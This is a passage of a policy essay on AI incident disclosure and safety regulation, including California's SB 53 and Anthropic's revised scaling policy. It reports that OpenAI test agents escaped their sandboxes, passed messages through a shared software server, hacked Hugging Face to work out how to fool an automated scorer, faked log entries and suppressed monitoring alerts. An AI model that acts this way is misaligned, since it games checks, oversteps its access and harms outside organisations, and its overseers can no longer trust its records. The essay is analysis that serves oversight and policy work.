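System cards have expert readers who pass on what they find, such as Mowshowitz, who reviews the cards, and SecureBio, which corrected OpenAI's virology result. If the laws depended on customers reading the cards, Ben-Shahar and Schneider would probably be right, because very few customers are likely to read one before they use a chatbot.

The advocacy group Environmental Defense made the Toxics Release Inventory much more useful in 1998, when it spent about $450,000 on Scorecard, a website built from data that was already public. People could enter their postcode to see which factories were polluting their county, then send a ready-made message to the company's president. Almost immediately, the head of the chemical manufacturers' association warned his members that they would have to cut their releases further.

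The summaries of internal use that large developers send to California are confidential, so nobody can build a Scorecard from them, and they have to influence companies through the officials who read them. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for choosing disclosure over rigid technical rules, but warns that quarterly filings could become a formality. Developers must file even when nothing has changed, and the state learns little unless somebody analyses the filings. The summaries could still make managers look harder at their own models, as the water reports may have done. For example, a company that has to state what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews may discover that it has never measured this.

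### Can the readers do anything about what they find?

A business that doesn't like a model's system card can buy another company's model. This gives customers more power over AI companies than over their water supplier, provided that the rival's card shows a safer model and the business is willing to accept any higher price or loss of ability.

The EU's AI Office can order a model off the market, while California's Office of Emergency Services can't even require a better filter. If state governments caused much of the fall in toxic releases, as Bui believes, this difference in powers may matter more than the wording of the reports.

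Legislators can act on any report, though slowly. The first toxic-release figures helped change the law within a few years because they showed a problem 34 times larger than the best-known estimate. An AI company's statement that its risk is "low" is unlikely to have that effect.

Rivals can use technical details immediately. When one company catches a disguised request for a virus, the others can use the same method to test their own filters, but only if the company's report describes it.

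### Does the harm fall on customers or on strangers?

Food labels work partly because the buyer is usually the person who eats the food. Bui points out that toxic releases are different. Drivers who buy petrol don't breathe the refinery's fumes unless they live nearby, so the refinery's release figures affect their choice only if they care about the people who live there.

The worst harms in AI risk reports are more like toxic releases. If someone uses a model to grow a dangerous virus, most of the victims will not be the AI company's customers. A customer who wants help with harmless biology may even prefer a weaker filter. Anthropic's decision to loosen Fable 5's biology filters, whether or not it was right, shows that customers tend to push for weaker filters.

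Other risks do fall on customers. A business that gives an AI agent access to its computers has good reason to care whether the agent respects its limits, because the agent could delete the business's own files. Disclosure is therefore more likely to create market pressure against this kind of misbehaviour than against help with biological weapons. As a result, a company might improve the parts of its safety record that its customers notice and neglect the others. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work that predicts this: when a law requires companies to disclose one aspect of quality, they may invest in that aspect and cut back on others.

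Investors could correct some of this imbalance if they expected the company to pay for harm to strangers. That depends on the courts, and on whether the company would have enough money left after a catastrophe to compensate anyone.

### Can readers compare one company with another?

A water supplier either exceeded the legal limit for bacteria or it didn't, and the limit is the same in every town. But AI companies set their own thresholds and choose their own tests. For example, Anthropic's "CB-2" and OpenAI's "Critical" are on different scales. Readers usually can't tell from two models' system cards which model is more dangerous.

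A regulator could fix this for some risks by requiring a common test, such as having every company report how many of the same 1,000 attacks got past its filter. The figures would be easy to compare, and a company near the bottom of the list would want to move up. But like the pounds in the toxics inventory, the figures would leave out how dangerous each failure was, so a filter that let through 20 questions from a school textbook would rank below one that let through two usable recipes for a virus.

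A published ranking would also tempt companies to improve their scores by other means. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on hospitals and doctors, with some measures based on how many patients died. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that such report cards can encourage hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. Similarly, an AI company could get a perfect score by blocking every message that mentions a virus, which would force hospital virologists to use another model.

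## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about disclosure?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. This attack tests what disclosure can do more directly than the cases of toxic releases and tap water, which are only rough guides to AI. OpenAI had published documents about its safety practices before the attack, and several organisations published accounts of the failure afterwards.

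### What had OpenAI published before the attack?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on managing security risks, reporting to outsiders and reporting on its models. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company tells software makers about security flaws it finds in their products.

OpenAI followed the second document, a policy on flaws in other companies' software, in early July. Its agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI used to supply them with software. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July, a day after its security staff opened an investigation. But the policy doesn't cover misbehaviour by OpenAI's own models, and the public heard nothing about what the agents had done for another 15 days.

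A system card wouldn't have helped either, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. California might have learned something about the prototype from a confidential quarterly summary under SB 53, but the public wouldn't have.

### What failed, and who knew about it?

OpenAI ran its hacking tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers from which the agents weren't supposed to reach the internet or each other. The isolation was more important because OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full hacking ability. But agents in separate sandboxes could all reach the same copy of Artifactory, and they used it to leave each other messages and get onto the internet.

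OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms, but the staff who saw them let the tests continue or restarted them too soon. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and the account of the report to law enforcement comes from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving each other notes in Artifactory | Nobody at OpenAI until late May |
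| Around 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission | An internal team, which also sees an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to agents in a hacking test and decide not to stop the test | On-call staff |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory; OpenAI finds that someone has gained administrator access and closes the routes it knows about | Security leaders; JFrog, which hears about the flaw |
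| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests; agents get back onto the internet and build a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 16 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, which it has reported to law enforcement, without knowing who did it | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask about its own data | OpenAI still doesn't know that its agents were responsible |
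| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them with the break-in | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the message board at Black Hat, a security conference | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | The public |

A team inside OpenAI saw the warning signs more than six weeks before the break-in. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders who handled the July crash didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. So the first failure of reporting happened inside the company. Even an honest risk summary written by those leaders for California in the first week of July could have left out the most important facts.

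OpenAI was able to compare its own findings with Hugging Face's announcement. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. When OpenAI called, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them after the break-in and had found an OpenAI server name while investigating. OpenAI might have made the connection from the call alone, but because of the announcement, both companies already knew there was an attack to explain.

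### What did the reports add?

OpenAI's 37-page report covers the events from May onwards and the company's response. The 91-page report by METR and Redwood, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrates on the week of the attack. According to the report, about 1,200 agents used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

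The two reports explain the attack differently. OpenAI's report says the agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test, ExploitGym, by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But their written reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to reject answers they hadn't obtained by the intended method. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't actually check the method, so the attack didn't help them.

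This difference affects the remedy. A company that thinks its agents were trying to get the answers might only hide the answers better. If the agents were trying to fool the scorer, the company also has to protect the scorer and the logs from tampering.

The agents researched ways to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained faked entries, all on a small scale. This makes risk reports harder to check, because transcripts are some of the best evidence a reviewer can get. Even if a company honestly hands over every transcript, the reviewer may also need records that the model couldn't have changed.

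OpenAI's report still has gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's report contains more technical evidence. METR and Redwood couldn't fill all of these gaps. Their review didn't cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. They also had so many long transcripts to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

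As a result, the public has only OpenAI's account of why staff let the test continue on 27 June and why the company restarted its tests on 7 July. It also has only OpenAI's word that a model is over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when it runs with the set-up and instructions used in ChatGPT. If that figure is right, OpenAI had safeguards that might have prevented the attack but removed them for the tests.

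### Did disclosure make anyone safer?

OpenAI's publications did not keep the agents in their sandboxes. After 19 July, the company stopped the tests, cut the sandboxes off from the internet and locked away the prototype's weights. If it had taken these steps on 27 June, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened.

Disclosure helped others learn from the failure. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes for a new version of Artifactory list eight security flaws credited to OpenAI, so other companies could install the fixes. Safety researchers now know that agents in separate tests may find each other and divide up the work, and sandbox designers can plan for this. They also know that one warning sign was a crash that at first looked like an ordinary security problem.

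In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta announced that their own models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement led them to search their records or made it harder for them to stay quiet.

But these benefits came after the attack and went mostly to people outside OpenAI. The company had held much of the relevant information since May. It acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

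### How long did other incidents stay secret?

CNA reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Each delay in the table is the time between the event and the first public account of it.

Anthropic's dates in the table come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The date OpenAI disclosed the September escape comes from Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Australian case appears in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) describes the target as a government portal for health statistics.

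| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Delay | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days | The victim, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents' first message board | From 12 May | 5 August | 12 weeks | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models' breaches of three organisations | From April | 30 July | About 3 months or more for the earliest | Anthropic |
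| Meta model's hacking during tests | Date not public | In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack | Unknown | Meta |
| OpenAI agent's access to the Australian portal | June | 16 November at the latest | Up to about 5 months | Unclear; the lawsuit cites it |
| OpenAI agents' posts on a German wiki | Before September | 4 September | Reportedly weeks after OpenAI knew | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI agent's escape to an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | 5 days at most | OpenAI |

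The wiki incident is the clearest case of outsiders revealing something a company had kept to itself. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history. OpenAI admitted the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode.

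Two anonymous people told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI denied claims that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said it couldn't respond because Reuters and the researchers wouldn't show it their findings before publication. That may explain why OpenAI had no detailed answer ready, but if it already knew about the posts, it could have disclosed them without seeing anyone's findings.

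The researchers could find these posts because the agents had left them on a public website, and Hugging Face could report its own break-in because it noticed it. Outsiders have no such evidence when an agent misbehaves entirely inside a company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did for much of May and June. The table probably understates the usual delay because it can't include incidents that are still secret. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

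A company can be slow to discover an incident or slow to disclose it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that its agents were responsible, but only one more day to tell the public. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so it wouldn't have made OpenAI any faster. A company with poor monitoring can meet such a deadline and still leave incidents unreported because it hasn't discovered them.

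### Would SB 53 have required OpenAI to report the attack?

The attack probably wasn't a critical safety incident under the law, although this is less certain than it first seems. Three of the four kinds of incident the law defines require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Nobody died or was hurt in the attack, and nothing published suggests damage near $1 billion.

The fourth kind requires no harm. According to the text on AGORA, it covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

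OpenAI could argue that the agents tried to deceive an automated scorer rather than the company, that they did so during an evaluation, and that stealing data from Hugging Face is far from a catastrophe. California could reply that the scorer and the logs belonged to OpenAI, and that the exception for evaluations doesn't apply because ExploitGym tests whether a model can hack software, not whether it deceives its developer. That seems right, but the law doesn't specify how large an increase in catastrophic risk must be to count as "material". OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, which would help California's case.

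Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". He is almost certainly right about the wiki posts. He may be right in practice about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI would be the first to decide whether to file a report and would have a reasonable argument for not filing one. Even if it filed one, the report would stay confidential.

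The definition may have mattered most in May. If SB 53 had covered any loss of control over an agent, and the reporting period had started when OpenAI's internal team saw agents on the internet, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the break-in. California's Office of Emergency Services couldn't have stopped the tests, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and probably get a senior colleague to approve it. The leaders who restarted the tests in July might then have known about the message board.

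Governor Newsom has since asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

### What did OpenAI's new disclosure rules change?

On 16 September, 12 days after the researchers revealed the wiki posts, OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing incidents in which its models misbehave. It had said the framework would cover training and testing as well as products. OpenAI promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to CNA. This is a much lower threshold than SB 53's, since an incident doesn't have to hurt anyone or make a catastrophe more likely.

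OpenAI soon had an incident to apply the framework to. On 20 September, an agent got out of its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI disclosed this within five days. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Few companies would want to publish that, so the framework may have made OpenAI more open.

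OpenAI had improved its disclosure faster than its containment. According to California's complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI detected the September escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the training run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

The framework is also voluntary. OpenAI decides which events count and can rewrite the rules, and no regulator checks whether it has left anything out. California says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by mid-November but had told state investigators about more than 80. If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly disclosed about a third of them. There could be innocent reasons for the gap. OpenAI may still have been investigating some incidents, or the state may be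 separately counting small ones that OpenAI would group together. Without a list of all the incidents, outsiders can't tell whether either reason explains the difference.

### Why did California sue under general law?

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. No court has ruled on his allegations.

The suit's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests its models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that the testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state will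 have to weigh the potential harm from unsafe testing against the testing's social value.

The state also complains about OpenAI's answers to its investigation. Bonta's office served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint, which describes the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. Still, the investigation produced the figure of more than 80 losses of control. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

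OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times. It says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, and that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta partly support the last point, but they don't justify the decision to restart the tests in July. The state responds to the claim about severity by pointing to the Australian portal incident, but the public doesn't yet know enough about that incident to compare it with the Hugging Face attack.

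Press accounts of the complaint don't mention a separate claim under SB 53, and California likely had several reasons to rely on older, more general laws. SB 53 doesn't require secure test environments, and its definition of an incident may not cover the attack. Its ban on false statements covers what a company says about catastrophic risk and its own framework, while the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements about safety more generally. A judge can also do more under the older laws. Bonta wants an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

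The fines probably matter less. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. The total could be much higher if the court counted violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as one.

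A lawsuit can also produce information. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could provide "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Discovery could show what the on-call staff knew on 27 June, which METR and Redwood had no mandate to investigate. Myrow warns that the public may not see this evidence if the sides settle before trial.

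General law is a poor substitute for a rule about testing, though. Courts act slowly, usually after the harm is done, and a company can't easily tell in advance how much isolation a judge will consider fair. The judge must also decide technical questions that a specialised regulator could answer better.

The suit may also affect what other companies disclose. Bonta's complaint draws partly on OpenAI's disclosures, so lawyers for other companies might advise them to publish less about their next incident. But Bonta also faults OpenAI for what it didn't publish, which gives companies a reason to disclose incidents that someone else is likely to discover. That reason is much weaker for incidents that leave no trace outside the company's servers.

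## Can reporting take the place of technical safeguards?

A report can't stop a model from helping someone grow a virus, but a law that requires reports might replace one that requires safeguards. The level of risk would be the same if companies responded to the reporting law by building filters as good as those the stricter law would have required. The studies of toxic releases and drinking water give some reason to hope they would, although other rules already limited the harm in both cases.

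### How could a report prevent harm?

Suppose people try twenty times a year to get help with a biological weapon from a company's model, and every attempt would succeed without a filter. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| What the company does | Attempts that succeed each year | What a regulator who believes the report expects |
|---|---|---|
| Has no filter and reports this accurately | 20 | 20 |
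| Has a 90% filter and publishes nothing | 2 | No figure |
| Has a 90% filter and reports this accurately, but changes nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Improves its filter from 90% to 95% because it has to report the result | 1 | 1 |
| Has a 90% filter but claims 99% | 2 | 0.2 |

Only the report that leads the company to improve its filter prevents harm. The false claim of 99% doesn't let any extra attempts through by itself, but the regulator expects one attempt to succeed every five years, when ten will. The regulator may also rely on the false figure in other decisions. If it lets the company offer the model to ten times as many people, and attempts rise to 200 a year, it will expect two to succeed each year, but 20 will. That is as many as would succeed each year if the company had only its original customers and no filter.

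Other people can also act on a report, for example by installing fixes for the Artifactory flaws that OpenAI reported. Those fixes are safeguards too, even though somebody other than the AI company has to install them.

How useful a report is therefore depends on its accuracy and on what people do in response. Suppose a report has an 80% chance of revealing how weak a company's protection is, and readers who learn this have a 25% chance of getting the company to fix it. Required reporting then leads to a fix 20% of the time. If the company could improve its filter from 90% to 95%, reporting prevents an average of 0.2 successful attempts a year. If the company has no filter but could build a 90% one, reporting prevents an average of 3.6 of the 20 successful attempts a year, leaving 16.4. If a law required the company to build that filter and the company obeyed, two would remain.

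A reporting law would work as well as a law requiring a filter only if the reports were always accurate and always led to a fix, or if the company would have built the filter anyway. Some AI companies built filters against help with biological weapons before any state required even a report, so a reporting law can look sufficient to someone who looks only at those companies.

### Why might a state start with reports?

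The best argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules about most safeguards. Anthropic's own rules are an example. In 2023 the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy set a three-month interval between tests, the share of computing power to spend on elicitation, and a sixfold safety margin between a tested model and the next danger threshold. By October 2024 the company had loosened or dropped all three, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Because of the short interval, staff had tested often when they could have been improving the tests. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges in the policy's online history that its methods couldn't support confident predictions about the safety margin.

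If a legislature had copied those rules in 2023, it would have forced every company to follow a testing schedule that its inventor gave up after 13 months. It would probably have regulated the wrong things too, because language models were then mostly chat programs. Legislators would have concentrated on what a chatbot may say and had little reason to think about how to isolate hundreds of agents from each other, the safeguard that failed at OpenAI in 2026.

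Reporting laws also become outdated. Reason Foundation notes that the computing power developers need to reach the same ability has often halved in 16 months. At that rate, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today would need only an eighth as many in four years, or about 1.25 × 10^25. It would fall below the threshold in SB 53 and go unreported. That is a serious gap, but an outdated rule about safeguards can also make engineers keep maintaining a poor safeguard when they could be building a better one.

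Reports can also give legislators the evidence they need to write better rules. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench policies that don't work, while acting too late leaves people exposed to serious risks. A disclosure law lets legislators act early with little risk of entrenching a bad policy. If two companies build different kinds of filter and publish how many attacks got through, legislators can learn which kind works. They couldn't make that comparison if the law required both companies to use the same kind. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly argues for gathering evidence without freezing the technology.

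There is also a political argument that a modest reporting law in force protects people better than a stronger bill that was vetoed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, though he admitted that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

These are good arguments for requiring reports first, but they don't show that reports are enough. They assume that somebody will check the reports, learn from them and write better rules. Singer and colleagues, who want California's approach to succeed, write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts who first proposed "trust but verify", says that transparency alone is insufficient and cites tobacco companies' success in distorting public understanding of smoking. So even the approach's main supporters don't claim that reports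 can permanently replace safeguards. They disagree with its critics mostly about how long to wait and what to require in the meantime.

### What are the dangers of waiting for evidence?

Regulators often learn that a safeguard is weak when it fails. If a company claims that its filter lets through an average of 0.2 attempts a year when the true average is two, a regulator that hears about every successful attempt has an 86% chance of hearing about at least one within a year. Finding out after one failure might be acceptable for ordinary fraud or hacking, since the damage can often be repaired, as when Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords. But if the first failure starts an epidemic, the regulator finds out too late to help the victims.

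Waiting for better studies may not solve this. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the researchers finished. If new models keep coming out before studies are finished, regulators will never have complete evidence about the models people are using.

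An honest report also doesn't make a company pay for harm to strangers. Suppose a filter costs $50 million a year and prevents an average of $500 million a year in harm to people who aren't the company's customers. If the company expects courts to make it pay only $20 million of that, it saves $30 million a year by leaving the filter out. It could publish these figures accurately and still save the money, unless a reader could change its decision.

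SB 53 gives readers few ways to do that. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it identifies in a model already on sale. Stanford Law School adds that the law doesn't stop a company from releasing a model that fails the company's own safety tests. Both are right about the law's general duties, but releasing such a model would be illegal if the company's own framework ruled it out. The protection therefore depends on what companies promise in their frameworks and whether they leave those promises in place.

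### What happened when Anthropic rewrote its own policy?

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February, does not contain that commitment. The table draws on the new policy and on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, in which Williams and Freund compare the versions for GovAI, a research organisation.

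| Situation | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't keep a highly capable model's risk acceptable | Pause, with an exception if a rival was passing the same threshold without equivalent safeguards | Delay if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards and it doesn't |
| A model could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons | Filters and security at the level called ASL-3 | The same protection or better |
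| Hackers working for a government might steal the weights of a more capable model | A commitment to stronger security | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Anthropic plans better safeguards for the future | Required safeguards for each level of capability | Public goals that aren't binding, with Anthropic grading its own progress |
| The public wants to know the overall risk | System cards and other reports on individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months as well |

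Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argues that if it paused while its rivals continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also says that governments have acted slowly and that its thresholds proved ambiguous. One company may be unable to provide some of the stronger safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

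The old policy also gave Anthropic's staff an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold if crossing it would force an expensive pause. Williams and Freund report this as another of the company's justifications. The German banks had the same problem when a higher estimate of risk meant holding more capital. Attaching consequences to a report makes it more useful, but can also make it less accurate if the company that writes it bears the consequences. The best solution is to have someone outside the company decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

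People who had relied on the old commitment were angry. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. In a second post, he concludes that readers have to rely on trust because Anthropic can change the policy at any time. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. This is true, but Williams and Freund point out that many people thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

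Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to leave a promise in place that it won't keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, especially because these cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. Anthropic didn't weaken the safeguards it already had, and it credits the old policy with pushing it to build them.

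California could do little about such a rewrite, since SB 53 lets companies weaken their frameworks. The state probably could never have enforced the promise Anthropic dropped, because the company meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint from AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

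The change became more important in November 2026. In an investor filing dated 10 November, Anthropic indicated that it should treat its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI progress as already reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Under version 3.0, reaching this threshold commits Anthropic to research on better security, closer monitoring of its own AI development and Risk Reports with outside review. Security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves is only a recommendation for the industry.

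On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which reproduces his post, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic slowed down without a binding promise to do so, which is evidence in its favour. But it chose how long to wait, and nobody outside the company could have required the delay or can extend it.

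Competition is the best reason to doubt that self-written rules can replace legal ones. A company that promises an expensive safeguard may lose customers to a rival that promises less, and SB 53 holds each company only to its own promise. A legal minimum would apply to both. Anthropic says in its new policy that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now asks for legislation that goes well beyond disclosure, including compulsory testing and auditing.

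### Can a law set a minimum and leave the method to companies?

A legislature can require more than reports without specifying how to build a filter. It can require a result, or a minimum safeguard, and let each company decide how to provide it. New York's legislature tried this in 2025. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the bill that first passed would have required companies to have reasonable safeguards and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The amended act mostly follows California's reporting rules instead.

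A minimum matters most for the least careful company. For example, five companies might share the twenty dangerous attempts equally, and a duty to report might lead four of them to build 95% filters while the fifth builds none.

| What the law requires | Filters that companies build | Successes if attackers divide equally | Successes if all attackers choose the weakest filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | Four at 95%, one company without a filter | 4.8 | 20 |
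| A minimum of 90% only | Five at 90% | 2 | 2 |
| Both | Four at 95%, one at 90% | 1.2 | 2 |

Under the reporting law, four of the five companies build better filters than the minimum would have required, but the public is still less safe. If the attackers all move to the fifth company, the other four filters make no difference. Reports alone would work better than the minimum alone if they led the fifth company to build a 95% filter too, because only one attempt would then succeed. So the case for a minimum depends on expecting at least one company to keep a weak filter despite the reports. That seems likely, given how much companies' safety frameworks already differ in quality.

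The table also shows why a minimum shouldn't replace reports. Companies that only have to reach 90% may stop there, even if they could do better. Having to publish their results gives them a reason to exceed the minimum.

Rules about results give companies the most freedom, but the regulator needs a way to measure the result. It can count the attacks that get past a filter, but it can't wait for a catastrophe to learn whether safeguards against one work. For the worst risks, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that using its model or stealing the weights won't make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is close to a safety case and would need equally skilled reviewers. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of what counts as a good risk assessment.

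Minimum safeguards are easier to check because an inspector can ask a company to shut down a test and time how long it takes. But a company could meet a badly written rule with a shutdown procedure that works only during office hours. The law should therefore state what the safeguard must achieve, such as letting staff stop any test within ten minutes at any time of day. It should also let inspectors try the safeguard without warning.

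How quickly these rules go out of date depends on who can change them. Early drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General update its main definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change them. If an expert agency could revise a list of minimum safeguards each year, the objection that fixed rules go out of date would be much weaker.

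Giving an agency that power also carries risks. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, criticised Amodei's proposals because they depend on trusting the regulator, and because large companies with many lawyers could shape the rules to keep out competitors. This is a better argument against long, detailed rules than against a short list of basic safeguards, because a small company that may not be able to afford a compliance department can still disconnect a dangerous test from the internet.

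### Which safeguards could a law require now?

A safeguard is ready to become a legal minimum if companies already know how to provide it at a bearable cost and an outsider can check that it works. Several basic measures meet that standard, but some of the most important safeguards don't.

| Safeguard | Ready to require? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating dangerous tests from the internet and from each other | Yes | This is ordinary network security, and an inspector can try to get out |
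| An automatic stop when a model escapes, with staff on duty who can keep the test stopped | Yes | An inspector can stage an escape and time the response |
| Keeping records that the model can't alter | Yes | An inspector can try to alter them from inside the test |
| Limiting access to the weights and requiring a second person's approval | Yes | Anthropic listed such controls among its plans in 2024 |
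| Filtering requests for help with known chemical and biological weapons, if the model could give such help | Yes, but without fixing the design | Anthropic has had these filters since May 2025 at a cost it calls reasonable, and some rivals have similar ones |
| Protecting the weights from the most capable governments | No | RAND considers it impossible at present |
| Proving that a model has no hidden harmful aims | No | Evaluators have no agreed test, and models may recognise the tests they do have |

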